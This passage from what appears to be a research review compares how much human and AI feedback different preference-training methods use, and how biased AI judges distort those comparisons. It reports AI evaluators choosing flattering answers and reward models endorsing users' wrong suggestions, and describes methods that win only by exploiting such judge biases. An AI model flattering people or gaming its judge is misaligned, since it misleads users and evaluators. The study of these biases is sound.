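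A reported label count can leave out many of the judgments used to develop a model. Suppose, for example, that four developers each report using 2,000 human labels. To choose among saved versions of the model, each developer also has a judge compare every version with the starting model on 200 prompts. The offline and online DPO runs save five versions each, RLHF saves ten, and self-judging saves one after each of three rounds.

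| Method | Human training labels | Judgements by an outside reward model | Contributions from a stronger AI judge | Judgements for picking a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| RLHF with its own reward model | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Self-judging, trained on reasons for each label | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 written reasons | 600 |
| Online DPO on 10,000 new pairs | 2,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

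If people pick the checkpoints, the actual total of human labels ranges from 2,600 for self-judging to 4,000 for RLHF. If an AI judge picks them, every method uses some AI labels, and RLHF uses as many from the AI judge as from people.

Adding up each row would be misleading, because the 60,000 judgements in the last row contain no more information about people's preferences than one model learned in training. That can still be a lot for public reward models, since the Skywork collection, used to train several leading ones, has about 80,000 comparisons. A developer who uses such a model in effect adds a compressed version of those comparisons to the 2,000.

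Online DPO's reliance on an outside model is fine for general chat. On a subject that the outside model handles poorly, such as radiology reports, online DPO would probably lose much of its advantage over methods that don't use one.

### When the judge shares the bias of the labels

Labels taken from another model cause a further problem if that model, or one with similar preferences, is also used to judge which method won, as in the counselling and DeepMind experiments.

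Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured some of these tastes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they produced two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with much more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three AI evaluators (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

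Overall, the models disagreed with the majority about 39% of the time. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. The AI evaluators chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge that picks the flattering version of an answer 80% of the time adds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, to that version's score. Suppose method A makes a model's answers better by one point and method B only makes them more flattering. With this judge, A beats the starting model 73% of the time and B beats it 80% of the time. People indifferent to flattery would still prefer A's answers 73% of the time, but B's only half the time. The rewritten answers exaggerated each feature, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, but many differences between methods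 in this field are even smaller.

Judge bias can also distort a comparison of dataset sizes. A model trained on more labels from a biased judge learns the judge's biases more thoroughly, along with whatever else the judge rewards. If the same judge also evaluates the model, the extra labels look more valuable than they are. The bias needn't be strong in the data. In a sample from the Skywork collection, when only one of two answers used jargon, that answer won just 54% of the time. Yet reward models trained on this collection favoured jargon far more often than people did.

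A different AI judge won't necessarily be less biased, since the evaluators as a group leaned towards flattery. Judges can also err in different directions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, asking each to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one. An older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded to more than twice the length. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, penalised the padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

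A method that makes answers longer could therefore win under one judge and lose under the other, with no difference in quality. Many of the experiments on self-judging and semi-supervised training report length-corrected win rates, which reduce this problem but don't correct for flattery, formatting or style.

Fein and colleagues also tested what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer. Reward models favoured agreeing with the user's mistake on 24% to 63% of the questions they had got right without a suggestion, depending on the model. The rates ranged from 24% to 43% even among three models that the same developer had trained by the same process from different language models, so testing a reward model is evidently more informative than knowing how it was trained.

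A bias towards a particular style is harder to notice. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing, compared with that of nine others. The reward models' scores were weakly correlated with this measure, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. A judge biased towards one model's style would favour any method that imitates that model. This is a particular concern for the semi-supervised results described earlier, in which most of the gain came from imitating ChatGPT's answers and the judge was a GPT model. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models are also sensitive to the style of OpenAI's models, but they couldn't test this.

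Some biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal representation that corresponded to length, and removing it brought the scores for long and short correct answers closer together with little loss of accuracy. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because it made reward models less willing to endorse right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, which reduced the share of such pairs on which it disagreed with most people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

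### Designing a fair test

A fair test would train RLHF, offline DPO, self-judging and online DPO from the same starting model, at budgets of 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 outside labels. The budget would include every label used to choose settings or decide when to stop training. With 1,000 labels, for example, a method might train on 800 and keep 200 for those decisions. All four methods would get the same unlabelled prompts and could sample the same number of answers, so that gains from extra computing time wouldn't be mistaken for better use of labels. None would use an outside reward model, though the experiment would be worth repeating with the same public reward model available to all four.

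The KL budget needs retuning at every dataset size. Otherwise, a method that trained for too long on a few labels will seem to need more labels. Yu and colleagues found that the best β for DPO was about the same at different sizes, which would make tuning easier. But their results with 1,000 pairs differed too little to show which β was best, and drift from the reference model also depends on the number of updates. Each method should therefore get the same number of attempts to choose both β and the stopping point, using only its own held-out labels.

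Repeating runs will probably use the most compute. The variation between seed sets in the self-judging experiments by Kim and colleagues suggests that win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. An experimenter would therefore need about nine runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between methods. Testing four methods at four dataset sizes would take 144 runs, which is feasible with small models.

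Human labels are a bigger obstacle. The offline methods can share one pool of 10,000 comparisons, but online DPO needs new labels in every run because each run produces different answers. Nine runs at each of the four sizes would need 128,700 labels, which would cost at least $128,700 at a dollar each. This may be one reason nobody seems to have done the experiment.

A version that needs fewer human labels would use a simulated judge at every dataset size and repeat only the 1,000-label runs with people, which would take 9,000 human labels for online DPO. The human runs would be an important check, because simulated labels can change the results. In the robot experiments by An and colleagues, one reward-based method did much worse when a script that followed the true reward replaced the human labellers.

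The final evaluation needs a judge that had no part in the training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. This shows when training has exploited errors specific to one half of the data, and the paper found that such overfitting grew as training went on. But the same labellers supplied both halves, so exploiting a taste they share would raise both scores. The split also leaves half of the labels for training, which is a serious loss when there are only 300.

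People who labelled none of the training data would be better judges of the finished models. With 500 judgements for each combination of method and dataset size, or 8,000 in all, each win rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. That is enough to confirm a difference of six or seven points between methods. Experimenters could use an AI judge to look for smaller differences if they first tested it on rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues and published its biases with the results.

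Some of this evidence could come from ordinary research. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* recommends that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much better the whole dataset works than 10% to 25% of it. For offline methods, this takes only a few more training runs and no new training labels, since a researcher with 10,000 comparisons can also train on 1,000 of them.
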